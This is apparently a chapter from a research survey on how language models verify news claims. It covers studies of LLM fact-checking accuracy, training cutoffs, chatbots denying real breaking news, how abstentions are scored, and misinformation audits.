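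Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, also use three verdicts: entailed, contradicted and neutral. They asked 20 models to list every fact they could about a subject, as triples. The judge, Gemma 4 26B, compared each triple with the ten most relevant passages from Wikipedia and the web. To measure recall, the judge also checked whether each known fact about the subject followed from the model's list.

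Giordano and Razniewski's scoring is stricter than LLMpedia's, because they count neutral verdicts against precision, whereas LLMpedia leaves those claims out. On average, 64% of the models' triples were entailed, 24% were neutral and 12% were contradicted. Precision is therefore 64% by their rule, but would be about 85% by LLMpedia's. For LLMpedia's own articles, precision is 97% by its rule and 68% by Giordano and Razniewski's.

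Giordano and Razniewski tested the judge on facts taken from Wikipedia, and it accepted 91.5% of them. When they replaced the object of each fact with one from another subject, it accepted 2.2% of the altered facts. It accepted only 56% of the facts taken from web pages, mostly because the search missed the relevant passage or the extracted facts were poor.

Giordano and Razniewski's error analysis tries to separate these search failures from overly strict reading. In 19% of the neutral verdicts on the models' triples, the judge's explanation was that the passages did not explicitly state the fact. One triple placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, a part of Kolkata, but the passages gave its location only as Kolkata. They treat such cases as a sign that ten passages were too few.

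In the recall test, the judge saw the model's whole list, so there was no search. In this test, 7% of the neutral verdicts had the same kind of explanation, which the paper attributes to strictness. For example, one model's list described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length, but the judge didn't accept this as enough to show that it was a branch line.

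We can't tell the two causes apart from the explanation "not explicitly stated" alone, and it may also accompany a correct verdict. But the percentages do set a rough limit on how much these cases could have lowered the scores. If all of them should have counted as entailed, average precision would rise from 64% to about 69%, and average recall from 19% to about 24%. For recall, that increase is about a quarter of the original score.

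## True news that chatbots would not confirm

Developers train a language model on text up to a certain date, its *training cutoff*. Without a search tool, the model has no information about later events, however well known they have become. In 2023, ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of 20 true headlines that researchers showed it. In January 2026, ChatGPT denied an event that major news organisations had already reported.

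### Forty headlines and an early ChatGPT

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT's fact-checks help people judge the news. They preregistered their predictions and analysis plan. They used 40 real headlines about US politics, half of them true, with equal numbers favourable to Democrats and to Republicans. For each headline, they told ChatGPT 3.5 that they had seen the claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. Three of the researchers then sorted the replies.

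| | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT accepted no false headlines, so its precision was 100%, but its recall was only 15%. It was unsure about most of the true headlines it failed to confirm, rather than calling them false. Its typical "unsure" reply was that the event was possible but that it had no information on whether the event had happened. When it did label a true headline "true" or "false", it was wrong four times out of seven. Prompts that forced it to choose between the two labels did not improve its overall accuracy.

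The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so ChatGPT was less likely to have seen them in training. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem". Because of this age difference, the verdicts can't show how much of the imbalance came from missing knowledge and how much from a strict threshold for saying "true".

### What the verdicts did to readers

The experiment had 2,159 US participants. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, some could click to reveal ChatGPT's fact-checks, and some saw fact-checks written by people. The table shows, in percentage points, how each kind of fact-check changed the gap between the percentages of true and false headlines that participants believed or would share.

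| Fact-checks | Belief | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, shown on request | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Written by people | +18.1 | +9.0 |

Only the changes from human fact-checks were statistically significant. ChatGPT's average effect was roughly zero, but its effect was larger in some cases. When it labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points and willingness to share rose by 10. When it confirmed a true headline, willingness to share rose by 11 points.

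ChatGPT caught 18 of 20 false headlines, yet its fact-checks didn't help readers. Results from human fact-checks suggest why. These were correct on every headline, but they lowered belief in false headlines by only about 2 points, while they raised belief in true headlines by 16 points. Nearly all of their benefit came from confirming true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely did.

Its mistakes also had a measurable cost. The four wrongly rejected headlines were a fifth of the true ones, so a 13-point fall in belief in them lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. The two false headlines it was unsure about raised average belief in false headlines by 0.9 points. Together, these account for 3.5 of the 4.5 points in the table. (The whole 4.5 could still be chance.)

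The comparison with human fact-checks isn't perfectly fair to ChatGPT. DeVerna and colleagues recruited the human fact-check group about a year later, and those fact-checks also described the publisher's reputation, which may have persuaded people on its own.

An "unsure" verdict could make people more likely to believe a false headline for two reasons. A reply that begins "It is possible that" may sound like mild support, and readers who expect a fact-checker to warn them about false claims may treat the lack of a warning as a good sign. That would have been sensible here, since 13 of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about were true. But the effect on false headlines was measured on only two headlines, so something particular to those two could explain it.

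Letting people choose when to see a fact-check didn't solve the problem. When ChatGPT had correctly judged a headline false, participants who clicked to see its verdict believed the headline 29 points more often than those who didn't click. People may have looked up headlines they already believed and then ignored the answer, so the verdict probably didn't cause the difference.

Of ChatGPT's "false" verdicts, 82% were right, partly because half the headlines in the experiment were false. In a news feed where 95% of the headlines are true, the same error rates would make about four in five of those verdicts wrong. The experiment had only twenty true headlines, too few to estimate precisely how often ChatGPT rejects them. But even if the rate were 8%, the bottom of the margin of error, most of its "false" verdicts in that feed would be wrong.

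These results come from an early 2023 version of ChatGPT, which DeVerna called "now outdated" in an interview for Dolan's *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (2025).

### "That didn't happen"

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also rejected the premise and suggested that any such reports "likely originate from misinformation". Marcus, whom Wired had asked to comment on the failures, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got the story right.

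ChatGPT's denial was worse than most of its replies in 2023. Readers who are told that a model has no information know to look elsewhere, but being told that the event didn't happen, and that sensational headlines caused the confusion, gives them a reason to distrust accurate reports. The Tow Center worries that such answers could persuade people that somebody has manipulated them.

The Tow Center considers Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". That seems too generous, since the date applies only to his presidency. The same answer also included the undated claim that there had been no invasion leading to his capture.

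### How much a missing record is worth

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, about 16 months before the raid, so its training data could not show whether the raid had happened.

Let k be the probability that the model would have a record of an event if it had happened. Assume that the model never has a record of an event that didn't happen. Finding no record then has a likelihood ratio of 1 − k, so

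odds after finding no record = prior odds × (1 − k)

Suppose the model starts by giving a surprising claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Event | k | Probability after finding no record |
|---|---|---|
| Major event, long before the cutoff | 99% | 0.1% |
| Minor event, or one just before the cutoff | 50% | 5% |
| Any event after the cutoff | 0% | 10% |

If somebody claims that US forces captured a foreign president in 2015, the model's lack of any record of it is strong evidence against the claim, because thousands of articles would have mentioned it. If the claim is about a capture in 2026, the lack of a record is not evidence. The probability should stay at 10%, and a model that lowers it to 0.1% has used the first row of the table instead of the third.

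This mistake can remain after the model searches for evidence. Suppose it finds news reports that are 100 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the model initially gave the claim a 10% probability, it now gives it 92% and accepts it. If it started at 0.1%, it reaches only about 10% and still rejects the claim, even though it weighed the reports correctly.

A related mistake is to treat an old record as current. A leader with a 1% chance of leaving office each month has about a 15% chance of having left after 16 months. A model whose training data shows the leader in office should allow for this, but chatbots often seem not to. In a study described by Tech Brew (2025), they struggled to keep up with new European leaders and the new pope.

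To choose the right row of the table, a model needs today's date and the date its knowledge ends. The second date is harder to determine than it sounds. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which answer quality dropped. The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know.

| Model | Cutoff according to developer | Drops in answer quality | Declined to answer after last drop |
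|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge thinned out almost two years before its official cutoff, so for much of that period the middle row of the earlier table would fit better than the first. The cutoff dates that models give for themselves are no more reliable than the official ones. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before its answers got worse, and Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early.

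GPT-OSS-120B also still answered two thirds of the questions about events that took place after its knowledge had faded. These were open questions rather than claims to verify, and all four models are from 2025, but the models differed considerably in how readily they abstained, even when explicitly allowed to.

### Deciding whether to search

ChatGPT could have searched the web for news of the raid. Two days later, the Tow Center asked it Wired's question, and it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concludes that the problem was that ChatGPT did not search consistently. The Tow Center calls the denials a product defect, because the companies advertise search as the way around the training cutoff. Wired had called them "expected behavior" for systems with a cutoff.

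A couple of hours after hearing from Wired, Marcus found that ChatGPT no longer made the mistake, and he suspects that OpenAI had patched it by hand. The two accounts are compatible, since a patch could have made ChatGPT search when asked about Venezuela. More news coverage or chance differences between replies could also explain the change. Repeating the question many times in the first few hours would have helped distinguish these explanations, but neither account describes such a test.

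According to the Tow Center, chatbots don't search for every question because searching is slow and uses a lot of computing power. An automated router determines when to search based on the question and its context, but companies don't disclose how it does this. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so might have given it fewer resources. If surprising claims are more likely to trigger such a flag, chatbots will check surprising true news the least, even though it most needs checking.

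A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether it should search, because the misreading that leads it to deny a true claim also makes it too confident to check. Suppose a wrong verdict is fifty times as bad as running a search, and a search would settle the question. The model should then search whenever its verdict has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. A model that correctly gives the claim a 10% chance of being true would search before answering "false", but one that has wrongly lowered that chance to 0.1% would not.

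A model that correctly gives a claim a 10% chance of being true is 90% confident that the claim is false, so a rule to search only when confidence is below, say, 80% can fail to trigger a search. A safer rule is to search whenever the event could have happened after the model's knowledge ends, however unlikely the claim looks.

Web search may also lead chatbots to repeat false claims. After companies gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions, the rate at which they repeated false claims doubled within a year, according to NewsGuard figures in Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

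### Later tests with current news

A search tool works best when somebody has already checked the claim. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave models claims that the website PolitiFact had already judged. GPT-4o did far better with search than without it, but it linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its replies. A story that is a few hours old usually has no such article. The researchers note that they did not test breaking news.

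Several tests from 2026 used current events, but they don't give separate error rates for true and false claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked chatbots questions with false premises, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Both tests use only false claims, unlike PAVE's set of true new events, so a chatbot that replied "That didn't happen" to everything would get a perfect score.

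A model without search also can't tell from memory that the event in the Maduro question happened and the one in the monastery question didn't, because both are surprising events from after its training. Making the model more likely to reject such premises would improve its answer to the monastery question but worsen its answer to the Maduro question.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports in February 2026. The best chatbots were right more than 90% of the time on multiple-choice questions about events that the BBC had reported hours earlier, which shows that search can work quickly. But a multiple-choice question usually takes the event for granted, so a chatbot with a high score might still deny the event when a user asks whether it happened. Stanford HAI's summary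 of the study, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), also describes "acute fragility" when the prompts were imperfect.

*NewsBench* (2026) counted false statements in answers about the news from chatbots that could use search. It found at least one false statement in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's and just over 40% of Claude's and Grok's. Denying a real event would count as a false statement, but so would giving a wrong date or inventing a detail.

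Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing both errors in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, though with an old model and without search. They wrote 40 true claims about subjects such as the Paris Olympics and a bridge collapse in Baltimore, and GPT-4o wrote 240 false ones about the same subjects. GPT-4o mini, whose training ended in October 2023, rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7 while playing various US adults.

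The model's ratings averaged 4.03 for the true claims and 3.75 for the false claims that it reported having no factual basis to judge. It rated a true claim above one of these false claims about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both averages are near the middle of the scale, roughly where a model without information should rate them. The average for true claims may be slightly too high because a few of them concern things from before the cutoff, such as the 2022 founding of Project 2025, a conservative policy programme.

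Guo and colleagues then told the models about persuasion tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear. The next table shows how the average ratings changed for true and false claims that each model had no basis to judge.

| Briefing | GPT-4o mini: true / false | Gemini 2.5 Flash: true / false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 / 3.75 | 5.26 / 4.38 |
| Persuasion tactics | 4.20 / 2.90 | 4.82 / 4.38 |
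| Tactics, plus a reminder that persuasion doesn't make a claim false | 4.69 / 3.03 | 5.40 / 3.44 |

Without the reminder, the briefing made Gemini doubt true claims more but did not make it doubt false claims any less. With the reminder, both models got better at telling true claims from false ones. But the method depends on style, so it should help when false claims use more of these tactics than true ones. It offers little help with a short, plainly worded claim, such as one that US forces have captured a president.

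People given the same briefings did not become more cynical. In an experiment with 749 US adults, average belief in true claims was almost the same with each briefing as with none. The full briefing, with the reminder, widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics but by only 0.04 on familiar ones. The average improvement across all claims was not statistically significant.

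## Adding web search to a news fact-checker

ChatGPT denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured when it answered without searching, but answered correctly when it searched. Searching can also introduce mistakes. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), Yao, Sun and Xue had GPT-4o check the same 697 news claims with and without Google results. With the results, GPT-4o left far fewer claims undecided but gave almost three times as many wrong verdicts.

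### Invented stories, split into claims

Yao and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to write 92 news stories. Every prompt contained a falsehood about what happened, when, where or to whom. Some prompts described impossible events, such as the basketball player Kobe Bryant, who died in 2020, rejoining the Lakers. Others changed a detail of a real event, such as moving the women's final of the 2024 Australian Open tennis tournament from 27 to 20 January.

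The researchers split the stories by hand into 1,337 claims and added the date, place and people to each claim where the story made them clear. They then searched news databases, fact-checking websites and government records to label each claim true or false. Most were false, and of the 697 claims from GPT-4o's stories, 165 were true and 532 false, partly because one wrong date or place in a prompt could make several claims false.

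GPT-4o and GLM-4, both 2024 models, judged all the claims from memory. They were told that the date was 1 August 2024 and asked whether each claim was accurate or false. Both often abstained, though the prompt didn't mention that option. One reply, about a rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, was that the model had no information on future events and the user should check local listings.

### Why the models did better on true claims

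Yao and colleagues conclude that the models were better at verifying true claims than false ones, the reverse of what FactCheck found for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o correctly judged 87% of the true claims from its own stories, but only 39% of the false ones. Most of this gap comes from claims it gave no verdict on.

| Stories by / judged by | No verdict: true / false claims | Right when it gave a verdict: true / false claims |
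|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / GPT-4o | 11% / 56% | 97% / 88% |
| GPT-4o / GLM-4 | 15% / 70% | 97% / 95% |
| GLM / GPT-4o | 8% / 40% | 99% / 98% |
| GLM / GLM-4 | 12% / 51% | 95% / 96% |

When the models gave a verdict, they were about equally accurate on true and false claims in three of the four rows. If GPT-4o's abstentions on its own stories counted as "false", it would correctly judge 95% of the false claims and 87% of the true ones, which fits the usual pattern of higher accuracy on false claims. FactCheck's direct prompt allowed only "T" or "F", so a model that would have abstained in this test had to choose one of them.

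Yao and colleagues suggest that true claims are easier because they are more likely to appear in training data. This fits the abstentions, but a model can reject a false claim it has never seen, as long as it knows a fact that contradicts it. For example, knowing that the Australian Open final took place in Rod Laver Arena is enough to reject the claim that it took place in Margaret Court Arena. No such fact exists for an invented rave, and more than half of the false claims from GPT-4o's stories got the event itself wrong. The true claims in an invented story are more likely to be background, such as a tennis player's nationality.

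The difference may depend on which claims happened to be obscure or recent. In the 2023 headline experiment, the true headlines were the newer ones, and ChatGPT gave uncertain answers mainly on those. In both studies, the models abstained most on claims that were probably missing from their training data, whether true or false. Matched pairs of true and false statements about the same event would test the training-data explanation better.

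The comparison between local and wider news fits the idea of missing records better. GPT-4o failed on 80% of the local claims from its own stories and 39% of the national and international ones. These failures include abstaining and giving a right verdict for a wrong reason. The published totals imply that it gave no verdict on at least 61% of the local claims and at most 39% of the others.

The evidence on fixed and changing facts is weaker. Yao and colleagues compared lasting states, such as someone's nationality, with events.

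| GPT-4o on its own stories | No verdict: states | No verdict: events |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, temperature 0 | 47% | 45% |
| Majority of five replies, temperature 1 | 16% | 55% |

It is hard to believe that randomness helps the model with stable facts and hurts it with events, as these figures suggest. A majority of five replies should usually match the model's most likely reply, and the total number of abstentions hardly changed (315 and 310). GLM-4's figures shift in the same way. Mismatched state and event labels on the claims in the temperature-0 analysis would produce a similar result.

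### More verdicts, and more wrong ones

For the search test, Yao and colleagues used each claim from GPT-4o's stories as a Google query and put the titles and short snippets of up to five results in the prompt. The table counts a verdict as correct even if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims: memory → search | False claims: memory → search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 143 → 112 | 206 → 381 |
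| Wrong | 4 → 24 | 29 → 68 |
| None | 18 → 29 | 297 → 83 |

Overall, GPT-4o abstained 203 fewer times with search results than without them, giving 144 more right verdicts and 59 more wrong ones. The whole improvement was on false claims. With search results, it confirmed fewer true claims and wrongly rejected six times as many true claims.

The precision of its "true" verdicts also fell, from 83% to 62%. Both figures are low partly because three quarters of the claims were false. If half the claims had been true, the same acceptance rates would have given a precision of 94% from memory and 84% with search.

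This happened because search made GPT-4o worse at picking out true claims, not because its threshold changed. If we count every claim that it didn't call true as not accepted, d′ fell from 2.7 to 1.6 with search, while c stayed close to +0.3. GPT-4o was about as good at picking out false claims with search as without it (d′ of 1.6 and 1.7, respectively), but with search it said "false" more often.

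Search results helped GPT-4o mini on FactBench much more than they helped GPT-4o, but GPT-4o mini had passages from ten documents per fact there, while GPT-4o had only a few snippets. GPT-4o also had less room to improve, since it already confirmed 87% of the true claims.

Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing. In one case of irrelevant results, the claim was that the pianist Bruce Liu played Chopin's first piano concerto in the final of a 2021 competition. GPT-4o judged it false because a snippet mentioned Liu and the second concerto. In a case of faulty reasoning, GPT-4o first judged it false that Aryna Sabalenka was the second seed at the Australian Open, then explained that being ranked No. 2 usually means the same thing and ended by calling the claim accurate.

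Google returned no results for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o gave a verdict on 74 of them. For one, about a social media post by the basketball player Russell Westbrook, it cited "the provided snippets", although there were none. Yao and colleagues suspect that the model treats an empty list of snippets as a sign that no evidence supports the claim, so it guesses "false".

This guess works well on a set full of invented events. GPT-4o's verdicts were right 86% of the time when Google found nothing and 84% of the time when it found something. But true news from a small town may also be missing from the web, and the same guess would then falsely reject it.

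Some of the changes may be due to the prompt. Without search, GPT-4o had to answer from memory as concisely as possible. With search, it had to judge the claim "based on the snippets provided" and explain its reasoning. A model that follows this instruction may reject a true claim because the snippets don't support it. Yao and colleagues didn't test the second prompt without search, so the effect of the prompt can't be separated from the effect of search.

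### The same abstentions, scored three ways

Whether search improved GPT-4o as a fact-checker depends on how one scores abstentions. Suppose a verifier checks 100 true and 100 false claims. Without search, it judges 50 of each kind correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 40. Search then turns 60 of the 80 abstentions into verdicts, 40 right and 20 wrong, split evenly between true and false claims. The verifier now judges 70 of each kind correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 10.

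| Abstentions | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 83% / 83% | 78% / 78% |
| Counted as errors | 50% / 50% | 70% / 70% |
| Counted as "false" | 83% / 50% | 78% / 70% |

When abstentions are excluded, adding web search lowers both precision and recall, because the new verdicts are less accurate than the old ones. When abstentions count as errors, an abstention on a true claim is a false rejection and one on a false claim is a false acceptance, and both scores rise. When abstentions count as "false" verdicts, precision falls and recall rises. Precision after the search is 70 / (70 + 20) if abstentions are excluded or counted as "false", and 70 / (70 + 20 + 10) if they count as errors.

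The same three rules give these results for GPT-4o:

| Abstentions | Precision / recall, memory | Precision / recall, search | Accuracy: memory → search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 83% / 97% | 62% / 82% | 91% → 84% |
| Counted as errors | 30% / 87% | 43% / 68% | 50% → 71% |
| Counted as "false" | 83% / 87% | 62% / 68% | 93% → 83% |

Search improves accuracy only if abstentions count as errors. Counting them as "false" inflates the accuracy of the model without search, because 297 of its 315 abstentions were on false claims. On a set of mostly true news, a model that abstained as often would score poorly under this rule.

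The scale that Kalai and colleagues proposed removes the need to choose among these rules by setting a penalty for mistakes. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points and an abstention loses none, so GPT-4o's 144 extra right verdicts and 59 extra wrong ones lower its total by 33 points. Search raises the total only when t is below about 0.71. A newsroom that publishes the verdicts might want a higher t than that, while one that uses them only to decide what a journalist should check next could accept a lower one.

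### When "unknown" has to be true or false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that two verdicts can't describe what a model has learned. With K for what the model learned in training and ζ and ξ for two thresholds, they distinguish three cases:

true: P(claim | K) ≥ ζ

false: P(opposite of the claim | K) ≥ ξ

neither: both are below their thresholds

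A two-way classifier is built on the assumption that support for a claim and support for its opposite add up to one. Suppose a model has almost no information about a town, so support is only 0.1 both for the claim that the town is in a certain country and for the opposite claim. The classifier computes support for the opposite as 0.9 and labels the claim "false" with high confidence.

Writing this as probabilities is a problem because the probabilities of a claim and its opposite always add up to one. The argument works if P instead measures how much evidence the model has. Ordinary probabilities also allow a third verdict, as when a verifier abstains between 25% and 75%. But a probability of 50% doesn't distinguish balanced evidence from missing evidence, and that distinction would be useful when the verifier is about to search.

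To test the argument, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote claims that no model could have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They generated the names from common letter sequences and removed any that matched real ones. They mixed these claims with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 open models from 2024 with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each.

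The first classifiers learned to separate true statements from false ones using the models' internal states. A statistical method let them abstain when a statement didn't clearly resemble either kind. They should have abstained on the invented statements, but they often confidently labelled them true or false. A classifier trained on all three kinds of statement did much better, so the internal states do contain information that distinguishes the invented statements from the other two kinds.

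The models' own answers were also poor. In a multiple-choice test, they tended to overuse one label. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, for example, chose "false" too often. A model that is given a third category therefore won't necessarily use it well.

It's less clear that the third signal means "I don't know". Every unknown statement contained made-up names, so the classifier may have learned to spot strange words. "False" is also a defensible answer about a city that doesn't exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented statements are a stand-in for missing knowledge, and suggest testing with real facts that emerged after a model's training. This would be closer to the news, where the names are usually familiar and only the event is new.

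### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has tested leading chatbots on false news claims since 2024. Each edition of its *AI False Claims Monitor* uses ten false claims and gives every chatbot three prompts per claim: a neutral question, one that assumes the claim is true, and one from a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation. Analysts record whether the chatbot debunks the claim, declines to answer or repeats it. They count a claim as repeated even if the chatbot adds a caveat.

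| Edition | Repeated | Declined | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the two August editions in its headline. The company attributes the increase to web search, because chatbots stopped declining to answer and began to draw on unreliable websites. Yet debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. The chatbots improved by the company's broader "fail rate", which counts refusals as failures and fell from 49% to 35% (NewsGuard, 2025, press release).

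The editions in between make the explanation less convincing. According to NewsGuard's *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), refusals fell by about a third in one month, while repetitions stayed at 18%. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), refusals were down to 5%, but repetitions were only 20%. Most of the increase in repetitions came in the following month, when refusals had little further to fall.

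The choice of claims may matter more. With ten claims per edition, a single false claim that every chatbot repeats on every prompt adds ten percentage points to the average. A switch to web search doesn't explain Perplexity's results either, because Perplexity was built around search from the start. In August 2024 it debunked every claim, but a year later it repeated almost half, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Claude had the lowest rate in August 2025, at 10%, but that is only three replies out of 30.

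In January 2026, the average was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The latest edition, for May 2026, tested eleven chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude and DeepSeek. Its results are in a report for registered readers, and the public summary gives no repetition or refusal rate.

These averages are a poor measure of how often an ordinary question gets a false answer. A third of the prompts try to obtain misinformation, so a rate near 33% could in principle come almost entirely from them. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts by saying that real users write such prompts too. That justifies including them, but it doesn't make the average a fact-checking error rate. The prompts also contain no true claims, so they can't show how often a model rejects true ones. NewsGuard also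 has a commercial interest in the results, because it cites the 35% figure to promote its own AI answer service.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access, without using malicious prompts. Each chatbot answered a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives, and they left a narrative entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Google objected that such queries are rare.

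The sources a search finds still matter. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. This could be because the sources misled Claude, or because some narratives had little reliable coverage. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

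From February 2026, Full Fact put neutral questions to several models just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards, when the fact-check was available as a source. Over five months, it recorded 39 major errors, though it doesn't say how many questions it asked. Three models had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, and all three corrected themselves once the fact-check was online. But Gemini 3.1 Pro said that a real video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact had published the correct explanation.
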